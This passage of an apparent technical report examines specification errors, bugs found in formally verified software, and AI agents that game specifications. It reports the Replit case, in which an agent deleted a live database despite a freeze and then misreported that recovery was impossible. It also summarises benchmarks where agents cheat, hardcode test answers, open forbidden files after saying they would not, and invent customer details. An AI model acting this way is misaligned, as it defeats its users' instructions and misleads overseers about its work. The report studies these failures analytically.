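The factor k is probably above 1, because testers usually work from the same requirements as the programmers and so have no reason to test for something the document omits. A factor of 2 or 3 seems believable, but not 100. These numbers come from very different systems, so the calculation shows only that specification errors could be a modest share of defects and still account for a much larger share of accidents.

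Johnson and Holloway don't deny that requirements matter, and there is decent evidence that a substantial share of failures begin in the specification. Systems have failed disastrously while doing what their specifications called for, and inadequate specification was the largest category among the accidents HSE analysed. But this evidence doesn't show that most failures begin there, and the figure of "over 90 per cent" has no visible support.

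### What counts as a specification issue for agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar figure for AI agents. With the help of six expert annotators, the researchers analysed seven systems in which several language-model agents share a task, using more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 ways of failing and sorted them into three categories. As *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the results, "specification issues" made up 41.77 per cent of failures, misalignment between agents 36.94 per cent and problems with verifying the task 21.30 per cent.

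This figure and the 44 per cent for control systems measure different things, although they are close. *LumiMAS* (2025), which applies the taxonomy to monitoring agents, lists disobeying the task specification, disobeying a role specification, repeating steps and losing track of the conversation under "specification issues". So an agent that ignores a good instruction is counted as having a "specification issue". In this report's terms, that is a failure of conformance, and a gate or a proof might well prevent it.

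In a later version, which covers more than 1,600 traces, Cemri and colleagues call the category "system design issues". The new name is less misleading. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses it and gives a breakdown in which the category accounts for 44.2 per cent of failures:

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
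| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| The rest of the category, mainly not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |

None of these entries refers to a wrong specification. The closest is going ahead with an ambiguous task instead of asking for clarification, which accounts for 6.8 per cent of failures and is classed as misalignment between agents. Some specification mistakes are probably counted under the other categories. An agent may repeat steps because its designer never said when the work was finished, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes the taxonomy as focusing on design failures, including ambiguous prompts. But the percentages don't show how many failures came from a designer's omission and how many from an agent's disobedience.

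The choice of tasks further limits the evidence. The agents worked on problems such as programming and mathematics, where the researchers could treat the task as given. Such tests would not reveal, for example, that a company's refund policy was badly wrong.

The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports very high agreement between annotators, with a kappa of 0.88. This means trained people applied the labels consistently, but they could consistently file disobedience under "specification". Their agreement therefore also doesn't establish how many failures began in the specification.

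Other researchers have found it harder to agree. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently classified 536 failures of multi-agent systems. All three chose exactly the same categories in 280 cases, or 52 per cent. They agreed unanimously on the step where things went wrong in 396 cases, or 74 per cent. Exact agreement on categories was harder to reach because a failure could belong to several, but the gap suggests that people find it easier to say where an agent failed than why.

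Agreement between the annotators for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) was low at first, with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because many failures lay near the border between categories. Later agreement between a person and a language model on the names of failures was much higher, at 0.72 for cases from the literature and 0.81 for cases from GitHub. The researchers rightly treat agreement with a model as supporting evidence, and they had a second person label a sample without seeing the earlier labels.

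### What the rules allowed when an agent did harm

For the account holder, the useful figure would be the number of harmful actions that passed every check in force when agents were in real use. To classify such an incident, an investigator must know what people required, what they had declared and what the software enforced. Published incident lists seldom seem to be organised this way. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 production incidents in which agents overran their budgets, ran in loops or retried without limit. Many of these sound like cases where each call was harmless and nobody had limited the total, but an overrun can also happen when someone set a limit and nothing enforced it.

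The best-known incident from 2025 shows why the difference matters. That July, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs for its users. By the account he posted at the time, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

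Lemkin had said more than once, in plain English, that his live records must stay intact. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model. The agent had working access to the live database, and nothing blocked its commands from reaching the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

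A certificate that the agent had stayed within its technical permissions would therefore have been accurate but useless. Lemkin's own rule did forbid the harmful action, unlike the boundary that lets the duplicate invoice through, but nothing enforced it. A gate that blocked changes during the freeze would have saved the database, so this incident is better evidence that boundaries need enforcement than that people write them badly.

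## Errors found in formally verified systems

Several researchers have searched verified software for bugs to find out what still goes wrong after engineers prove that a system follows its specification. Lemkin's case can't show this because nothing enforced his rule.

Every proof about a program has a trusted computing base, which is everything the proof relies on without proving it. This includes the specification, the software that checks the proof, and the compiler, libraries and hardware that run the program. A mistake in any of these can invalidate the result even if the proof is correct. A product can also contain code that nobody tried to verify.

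### Three verified servers

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, carried out the founding study. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. The computers follow a protocol for staying consistent when one of them crashes or the network misbehaves, and even experienced programmers get such protocols wrong. Each system came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code, simulated disk and network faults, and found 16 bugs:

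| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| The layer joining verified code to the outside | 11 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive because the researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for them. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four established systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs in the sample, 12 were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one of these. The researchers warn against comparing the bug totals of the two groups, since the established systems are far larger and have many users to report problems.

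Most of the 11 bugs in the joining layer came from wrong beliefs about networks and disks, which are false domain assumptions in Zave and Jackson's terms. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's algorithm needed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can drop or duplicate messages. When an old update arrived a second time, the server could apply it again and overwrite newer data.

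One of the 11 is borderline. If one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of memory for nested function calls and crashed. The crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs.

The worst tool bug was in NuBuild, the program that runs IronFleet's verifier on each file. If the prover crashed, the verifier printed a line reporting no errors and then a line reporting the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the first line, so it reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood, and built it. The researchers noticed because IronFleet's download included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash every time.

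Fonseca and colleagues also built a test kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding most of those bugs, so that rate can't be used to predict how many new ones it would catch. The result does show that ordinary testing can reach most of the places where these proofs were vulnerable.

### A request that runs twice

One of the two specification bugs closely resembles the payments agent's problem with the electrician. IronFleet's servers take requests from clients over a network. A client that gets no reply resends its request, and the network may also deliver a message twice. If the request is "add one to the counter", the servers should execute it only once, however many copies arrive.

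IronFleet's code removed duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues showed this by changing seven lines to switch the removal off, and the program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the combined specification allowed the counter to have any value after a single operation.

IronFleet's developers agreed that the guarantee was missing but didn't consider this a bug. They had promised linearizability, which roughly means that a group of servers behaves like a single server, and they didn't take this to include running each request only once. They said they already knew about the omission and that the application on top could remove duplicates itself. They then added a comment to the code to make this clear.

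A library may leave a job to the application, as long as the application's programmers know about it. But Fonseca and colleagues didn't notice the omission at first, even though they had read the specification closely. A programmer who knew only that IronFleet was verified might well have assumed the usual guarantee.

The other specification bug was a simple mistake in an example program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that a photo exists whenever a post says it was uploaded. Instead, after confirming that the post read "Uploaded", it checked that the post wasn't empty, so the check could never fail. The developers agreed to correct it.

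### A hundred million attempts on lean-zip

A more recent test involved software that AI agents had both written and verified. Ten agents produced lean-zip, a program for compressing files, together with proofs in Lean. One of its main theorems is, in simplified form:

decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every file x smaller than 1,024³ bytes

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent attacked a program verified in Lean. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of mangled inputs. In about 19 hours it made 105,823,818 runs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

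The first was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. But a 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, and a larger sum starts again from zero. If a file claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the calculation becomes:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The program therefore reserves 23 bytes and tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

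The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archive headers, for which nobody had written any theorems. This code accepted the size stated in the header without comparing it with the size of the file, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. An agent makes much the same mistake when it proves facts about a value without checking the value against the official record.

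The result is good news for verified code, but the number of runs makes it look stronger than it is. Lean's rules exclude many memory errors before anyone proves a theorem, so the result is partly due to the language. The theorem above is also weaker than it looks, because a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it, as would one whose output no other program could open. Lean-zip isn't such a program, since its other proofs cover the compression format and checksums, but a buyer who saw only the headline theorem couldn't tell.

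### A wrong constant in libcrux

A recent argument about verified software concerns libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Its best-known component implements ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (2024), Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues described how they proved that this code never aborts unexpectedly and computes the right results.

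In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software, run by Nadim Kobeissi, began publishing bugs in Cryspen's libraries. Its post *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) first describes a fault that made a library produce different keys from the same input on different machines. Another engineer had reported this fault in November 2025. It was in unverified fallback code for processors that lack a certain instruction. The post also describes several bugs in other unverified code.

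A week later, Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported three more findings, two of which were errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM.

The simpler of the two is a wrong constant. ML-KEM saves space by rounding numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits, and the recipient later expands them again. Writing ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, the two versions of the expansion are:

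Standard: ⌊(3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

Libcrux's specification: ⌊(3329·x + 1664) / 2^d⌋

Adding half the divisor before rounding down gives the nearest whole number. The divisor here is 2^d, so half of it is 2^(d−1). The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down, and belongs in the opposite operation, compression, which divides by 3329. Someone had apparently used the same constant for both. With d = 1, the results are:

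| Input x | Standard | Libcrux's specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⌊1 / 2⌋ = 0 | ⌊1664 / 2⌋ = 832 |
| 1 | ⌊3330 / 2⌋ = 1665 | ⌊4993 / 2⌋ = 2496 |

A program that followed this specification would almost certainly have failed its first test. ML-KEM encodes each bit of a message as 0 or 1665 and adds some random noise, and the recipient picks whichever value is closer. The recipient would have had to guess, because 832 is about halfway between 0 and 1665, and 2496 is about halfway between 1665 and 3329, where the numbers wrap round to 0.

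Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error when it writes that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. They do for four of those values, but for d = 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and both give 0 for input 0.

The running code had the right formula. A linking proof was supposed to show that the code matched the specification, and attempting it should have failed and exposed the mismatch. But the build settings listed the module among those to "admit", which means accepting its claims without checking them.

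The other specification error left out an encryption conversion step that the running code performed correctly. The third finding was a false lemma stating that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, always fit into a single bit. The build skipped this module's proofs by default because they were slow, but Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) describes a similar error in the specification for digital signatures. The specification's multiplication function squares the first number and ignores the second, so 3 times 5 would be 9. Other statements in the specification rely on this function multiplying correctly, and nobody had proved them. The processor does the real multiplication, so the signatures were unaffected.

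### What Cryspen replied

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, gave the company's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), which appeared before Symbolic Software disclosed the wrong constant and so doesn't cover that error. Bhargavan accepts responsibility for the fallback bug, which was in code that didn't run on the machines used for testing. He stresses that libcrux is an early, partly verified release, that its guarantees extend only to the verified modules, and that users still need to test and review everything else.

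His main evidence comes from HACL\*, a cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. About 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and the library also includes 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, the team twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified lines, such as in code that handles byte order on different processors.

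This is a good record, though it comes from one of the project's leaders and includes only bugs that someone noticed. The two specification bugs deserve more attention than Bhargavan gives them. He writes that the team had to change the code as well as the proofs, so the code presumably matched a wrong specification, but the libcrux code was correct where its specification was wrong.

Cryspen's statement that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" may still be true on a narrow reading, despite the later findings. Two of them were in the specification, the third was in a lemma, and the build had never checked the proofs involved, so arguably the code was never verified. But this distinction would not help someone who chose the library because its documentation listed those modules as verified.

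The two sides also contradict each other about what gets verified. Bhargavan says all the code must pass verification before any change to the repository can be merged. Symbolic Software quotes the setting that skips slow modules and reports that no automated run ever turns it off. Symbolic Software's evidence is more specific, and readers can check the settings themselves.

Cryspen did act on bugs in running code. In March 2026 it fixed two errors in how libcrux checks signatures and credited their discoverer. The most serious bug was in hpke-rs, a related encryption library that numbered messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter returned to zero and the library began to reuse numbers that must never repeat. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the bug critical, with a score of 9.3. The project's advisory, as reproduced in the vulnerability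 database GCVE, names Kobeissi as the first to report the overflow.

Both parties have money at stake. Cryspen sells verified software and advice on using it. Symbolic Software sells security audits, ends one of its posts with an invitation to hire the firm, and in May 2026 released a competitor to hpke-rs with benchmarks against it. These interests are a reason to discount each side's account of the other's motives, but not the arithmetic, since anyone can check that 1664 / 2 is 832.

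### Gaps in the translation

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) brings the total to 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. It also finds the same types of failure in Cryspen's libraries and Amazon's verified cryptographic code. The companies differ greatly, however, in how well they document what they have verified and whether they run the proofs automatically.

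In April he turned to hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into the language of the prover. If the translation is inaccurate, the proof is about a different program from the one that runs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) explains five examples. In one, the code sets a bit to 1, but an annotation makes the prover assume that the bit is 0. Any claim can be proved from a contradiction, so the prover accepts every later claim in that function.

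Another example is a cipher that rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The prover's library records that rotation takes a number and returns a number, but not what rotation does. A version that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would pass the same checks and produce a weak cipher.

Kobeissi wrote these programs to demonstrate the gaps, so their errors aren't bugs in Cryspen's products. Symbolic Software also concedes that hax does verify simple arithmetic and loops with fixed limits. The examples show how a proof can go wrong when a developer makes a false assumption or the tools leave out a definition, but not how often this happens.

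### Wrong, missing and assumed

Proofs seem to have removed errors where they applied. Researchers searched three verified systems for months and found no protocol bugs, and HACL\*'s bugs occurred mostly in a small unverified fraction of its code. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in the verified compiler CompCert. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* reports that CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end and none were in its verified optimisation passes.

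The errors that remained lay mostly in what people had assumed or left out:

| Kind of error | Examples | Effect on the running program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Libcrux's constant, Chapar's photo check | None reported |
| Missing specification | Duplicate requests in IronFleet | None, because the code removed duplicates anyway |
| Missing specification | Lean-zip's archive reader | Crash |
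| Fault elsewhere in the trusted computing base | Verdi's snapshots, Lean's runtime | Lost data, memory overflow |
| Proof assumed instead of checked | Libcrux's linking proof and 12-bit lemma | None reported |

These kinds of error need different remedies. Checking every proof would have exposed libcrux's wrong constant, but it would not have helped IronFleet, whose proof was complete. Better tools can shrink the rest of the trusted computing base. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's machine code, so a compiler bug can't undermine the result. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor descriptions, still a lot for people to read carefully.

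AI is also making proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. As proofs cover more code, fewer bugs should survive in unverified wrappers and parsers, and specification mistakes may make up a larger share of the bugs that remain.

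Wrong specifications did little damage in most of these examples because a programmer had separately written code that did the right thing. Fonseca and colleagues call this redundancy. A verified component can violate a verified property only if the code is wrong and a mistake in the specification or the verifier hides the error. A payments gate has less of this protection because it enforces the specified boundary directly.

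Cryptographers can also compare their specifications with a public standard, which Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* notes is usually the source of truth. Anyone who looked up the ML-KEM standard could have shown that 832 was wrong. No public standard lists the bills an account holder owes, so an equally simple mistake in the payments boundary could go unnoticed until the agent had paid the wrong bill.

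## Agents that exploit a wrong specification

A mistake in the payments boundary matters more if the agent searches for a way to finish its task. Such an agent may try different calls until one passes the gate and works. Because the gate blocks only the bad actions that whoever wrote the boundary thought of, the agent may end up taking one that they missed.

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of an objective or rule while defeating its purpose. Researchers also call it reward hacking, especially when the objective is a reward used in training. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus points instead of following the course. Gaming can happen without intention to cheat, for example when a procedure generates candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one.

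### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system moves through a series of states, chooses an action in each and receives a numerical reward. A strategy (the field's word is "policy") fixes the probability of each action in each state. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that strategy π earns on average under the true reward, and J₂(π) for its total under a proxy, the stand-in that designers actually use. The two rewards are hackable if the available strategies include some π and π′ with:

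J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it dirty. Any increase in that proxy means at least one more of those two rooms is clean, which makes up for a kitchen left dirty.

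This protection disappears if the robot can also clean a room some of the time:

| Strategy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the kitchen, clean the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always clean the attic and nothing else | 1 | 1 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the available strategies contain an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities can be adjusted slightly in every direction. Then, if two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, they rank all the strategies identically. A proxy that ranks even one pair of strategies differently from the true reward is therefore hackable unless it is constant, which would make it useless.

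The proof relies on a strategy's total reward being a weighted sum. Each term is the reward for an action in a state, multiplied by how often the strategy takes that action there (with later steps usually counting for less). The true and proxy totals are therefore linear in the same frequencies. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other, and an open set leaves room to make that change. For the robot, the change is half an attic more and one kitchen less, which adds 0.5 to the proxy and subtracts 0.5 from the true reward.

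The theorem also covers the set of all strategies within any fixed margin of the best, so considering only good strategies doesn't avoid the problem. For finite sets of strategies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the strategies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. But the designer may not have found such a proxy, as the attic-only robot shows.

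The 2026 paper also proves a similar result for agents that plan with a wrong model of how the world responds to their actions. On large sets of strategies, a wrong model will almost inevitably rank some pair of strategies in the reverse of their true order. For models of the world, even limiting the agent to a finite set of strategies does not guarantee safety in general. A wrong model of this kind is a false domain assumption inside the agent. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes the bank rejects repeated invoices would predict no harm from submitting one twice.

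The theorem shows that hacking is possible, not that it will happen. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts every reversed pair, including pairs that no training process would ever encounter. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents exploit a gap.

### A goal inside a boundary

The payments boundary isn't a proxy in this sense, because it allows or blocks payments without ranking them. The pressure to pay the duplicate invoice, or to pay anything, comes from the agent's goal, not from the boundary.

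Suppose the account holder tells the agent to clear as many invoices as possible by the end of the month, and three are waiting. The water company wants 120 euros, which the account holder owes. The plumber, who isn't a known payee, wants 180 euros, also owed. The third is the electrician's duplicate. Each cleared invoice scores 1:

| What the agent could do | Boundary | Score | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
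| Pay the water company | Allowed | 1 | Met |
| Pay the plumber | Blocked | 0 | Would be met |
| Send the electrician 180 euros to pass on to the plumber | Allowed | 1 | Breached |
| Pay the duplicate | Allowed | 1 | Breached |
| Ask the account holder about the duplicate | Allowed | 0 | Met |

An agent that respects both the boundary and the requirement can score at most 1. An agent that maximises its score within the boundary gets 3 and takes two gap actions. In general, such an agent takes a gap action whenever the highest-scoring allowed option breaches the requirement.

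The payment through the electrician would rarely happen by accident. An agent has a reason to make it only because the boundary blocks the honest route, so a needless block can lead an agent to use a gap in the boundary. The airline agent used a similar workaround when it upgraded a reservation to make it eligible for cancellation.

The account holder could tighten the boundary, or change the goal so that an invoice counts as dealt with when the agent has either paid it or asked about it. Paying the duplicate and asking about it would then both score 1, so the agent would gain nothing by exploiting the gap, even though it would still be there.

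Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting either the available strategies or the optimisation. A gate only partly limits the strategies. It removes the forbidden calls, but the agent can still vary how often it makes each of the others, so much the same theorem applies to the strategies that remain. Real agents also follow instructions with habits acquired in training, rather than maximising an explicit score while they work, and how closely those habits resemble maximising varies widely between models.

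### How often agents take the opportunity

For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test environments, five of which involve no coding. They count an action as gaming if the developers or users didn't intend it and it scores highly on the stated evaluation. In the environment closest to the payments agent, a model records confirmed sales on the last day of a quarter. The valid sales don't meet its quota, but its emails also contain invalid ones that the recording tool accepts, such as a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. Every model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most environments. Grok 4 had the highest rates, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

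To find out where the behaviour comes from, the researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first that had been further trained in reasoning by reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The rate of gaming was higher in the second model in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent. These increases are relative, so a 170 per cent rise would take a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' reasoning. On average, rates rose by 301 per cent in coding environments and 43 per cent elsewhere.

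Some of the increase probably reflects ability rather than inclination, since the models without this training sometimes did not get far enough to cheat. Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

Newer agents appear in Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CHEATBENCH*, which covers ten categories of work. Most environments combine a demanding assignment, a context that makes it clear the agent should do the work itself, and a planted clue to a shortcut, such as the location of a colleague's answer. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but deliberately using it does. These are the percentages for some of the agents and categories:

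| Agent | Mathematics | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 40 | 93 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

The overall rates differ by a factor of seven, and a low rate in one category doesn't imply a low rate in another. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the rate. Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent when the researchers replaced its maker's software with a general-purpose alternative. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues and used fewer of those they found. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

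In one recorded case, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for a simulated promotion test. It wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next call. An operator who relied on the agent's stated reasoning would have wrongly expected it to leave the file unopened.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in text games so that a program could detect every exploit. The average exploit rate across 12 models was 17.2 per cent, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Several models never exploited some kinds of flaw. For most models the rate rose as the games got harder, which fits the plumber's case, where the agent has a reason to look for a workaround only because the direct method is unavailable.

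### When the search does the gaming

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied coding agents on 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. The researchers kept back other tests that combined the same features, and measured:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The written specification required everything the hidden tests checked, so a program that met it would pass both the visible and hidden tests, with no gap between its two scores. Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

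In one case, a search procedure asked a coding agent for successive versions of a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and kept the version that scored best on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Another had only stored the answers to the visible tests, and it passed 97 per cent of those and none of the hidden ones. Because the search ranked versions by visible score, it chose the second as the final product. A payments system that generated several plans and ran whichever cleared the most invoices would have the same weakness.

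But such deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps arose because an agent built features that worked separately but not together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but much of it looks like ordinary bad engineering that the visible tests didn't catch. This may explain why stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench while newer models cheated more than older ones in CheatBench, since better models build more coherent programs but are also better at finding shortcuts.

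When the researchers added visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but rose by 25 points for the compiler.

### What lowered the rates

Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail can work very well. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' environments, models had to complete several tasks, but the instructions for one were missing, and some models invented an answer. When the researchers told models to skip anything they couldn't do, the rate of invented answers fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. This instruction is much like letting the payments agent score a point for asking about an invoice. The same measure worked less well in the two environments where models had to write code that passed a faulty test.

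Telling models not to use the specific exploit brought gaming close to zero in the sales environment and reduced it for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that real operators couldn't write such precise instructions because they won't know every exploit in advance. More general reminders helped in the other benchmarks, but not reliably. In Roth and colleagues' games, rates fell as the instructions became stricter but never reached zero overall. In CheatBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often when told to submit its own work.

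This is encouraging for anyone who can identify a gap, because adding a sentence to the instructions may remove most of the danger even if the gate can't enforce it. It helps less with the duplicate invoice, because the account holder hasn't thought of that case.

### From graders to policy boundaries

Most of these experiments involve graders, unit tests, games or planted files. None measures how often an agent finds a gap in a company's refund policy or a list of approved payees, so applying the results to declared boundaries is an inference.

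In many CheatBench tasks, the computer's permissions allowed the agent to open a file that the evident purpose of the assignment forbade it to open. Opening the file was effectively a gap action. The sales tool that accepts invalid sales resembles a gate with a loose rule. If training on problems with checkable answers makes models more likely to game a sales quota, the behavior extends beyond the tests on which they learned it.

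But these rates don't apply directly to deployed agents. The researchers planted an opportunity in nearly every task, and many of the tasks were very hard or impossible to complete honestly. A payments agent may go for weeks without encountering a gap that would help it. The benchmarks estimate how often an agent uses an opportunity, but the harm also depends on how often opportunities arise. Nobody has published that frequency for declared boundaries.

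### Did blocking drive agents to other unsafe routes?

One study's evidence about gates supports a weaker conclusion than the one Dantas and colleagues draw from it. They cite it for the finding that blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions mostly left safe and correct completion below 5 per cent, and they attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes. If that explanation is right, the study is direct evidence that agents search for gaps, as the argument about goals predicts.

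In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer service benchmark behind the airline and retail results above. They used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, rather than a deterministic gate. It reviewed each proposed action against the policy and could send it back for revision. The 94 per cent figure is for GPT-OSS-20B in retail only.

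The low rate of safe success was there before anyone blocked anything:

| Model and domain | Success without verifier | Safe success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

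The verifier left safe success unchanged or slightly higher, so it can't have caused the low figures. Rejections also did little harm to an agent's chances. Among episodes with a planning stage and a verifier, those with a rejection but no other error succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for those with neither. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since agents with a verifier used 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as agents without one.

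The main violation was inventing information. An audit program found details the agent had made up, such as a customer's name or an order number, in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. In one case, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent tried a made-up name and postcode. The system accepted them and opened an account, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

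The verifier stopped 94 per cent of unsafe proposals, yet nearly all of that model's successful retail episodes still contained a violation. The most likely explanation is that the verifier and the audit checked for different things. The verifier would then have enforced its rules well, but those rules left out the most common violation. Sah and colleagues say that a verifier which only reads text can't easily tell whether an identifier came from the customer or from the model. They suggest a gate that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the conversation's records.

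Sah and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to agents that couldn't find a compliant alternative after a rejection. Repeated attempts were rare, and over 95 per cent of rejection streaks were only one rejection long. They acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, and Dantas and colleagues give the evidence their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on one study. Elsewhere, gates have raised task success. Reddy and colleagues attribute their gain to blocking actions that would have changed the database in ways that made the task impossible to complete.

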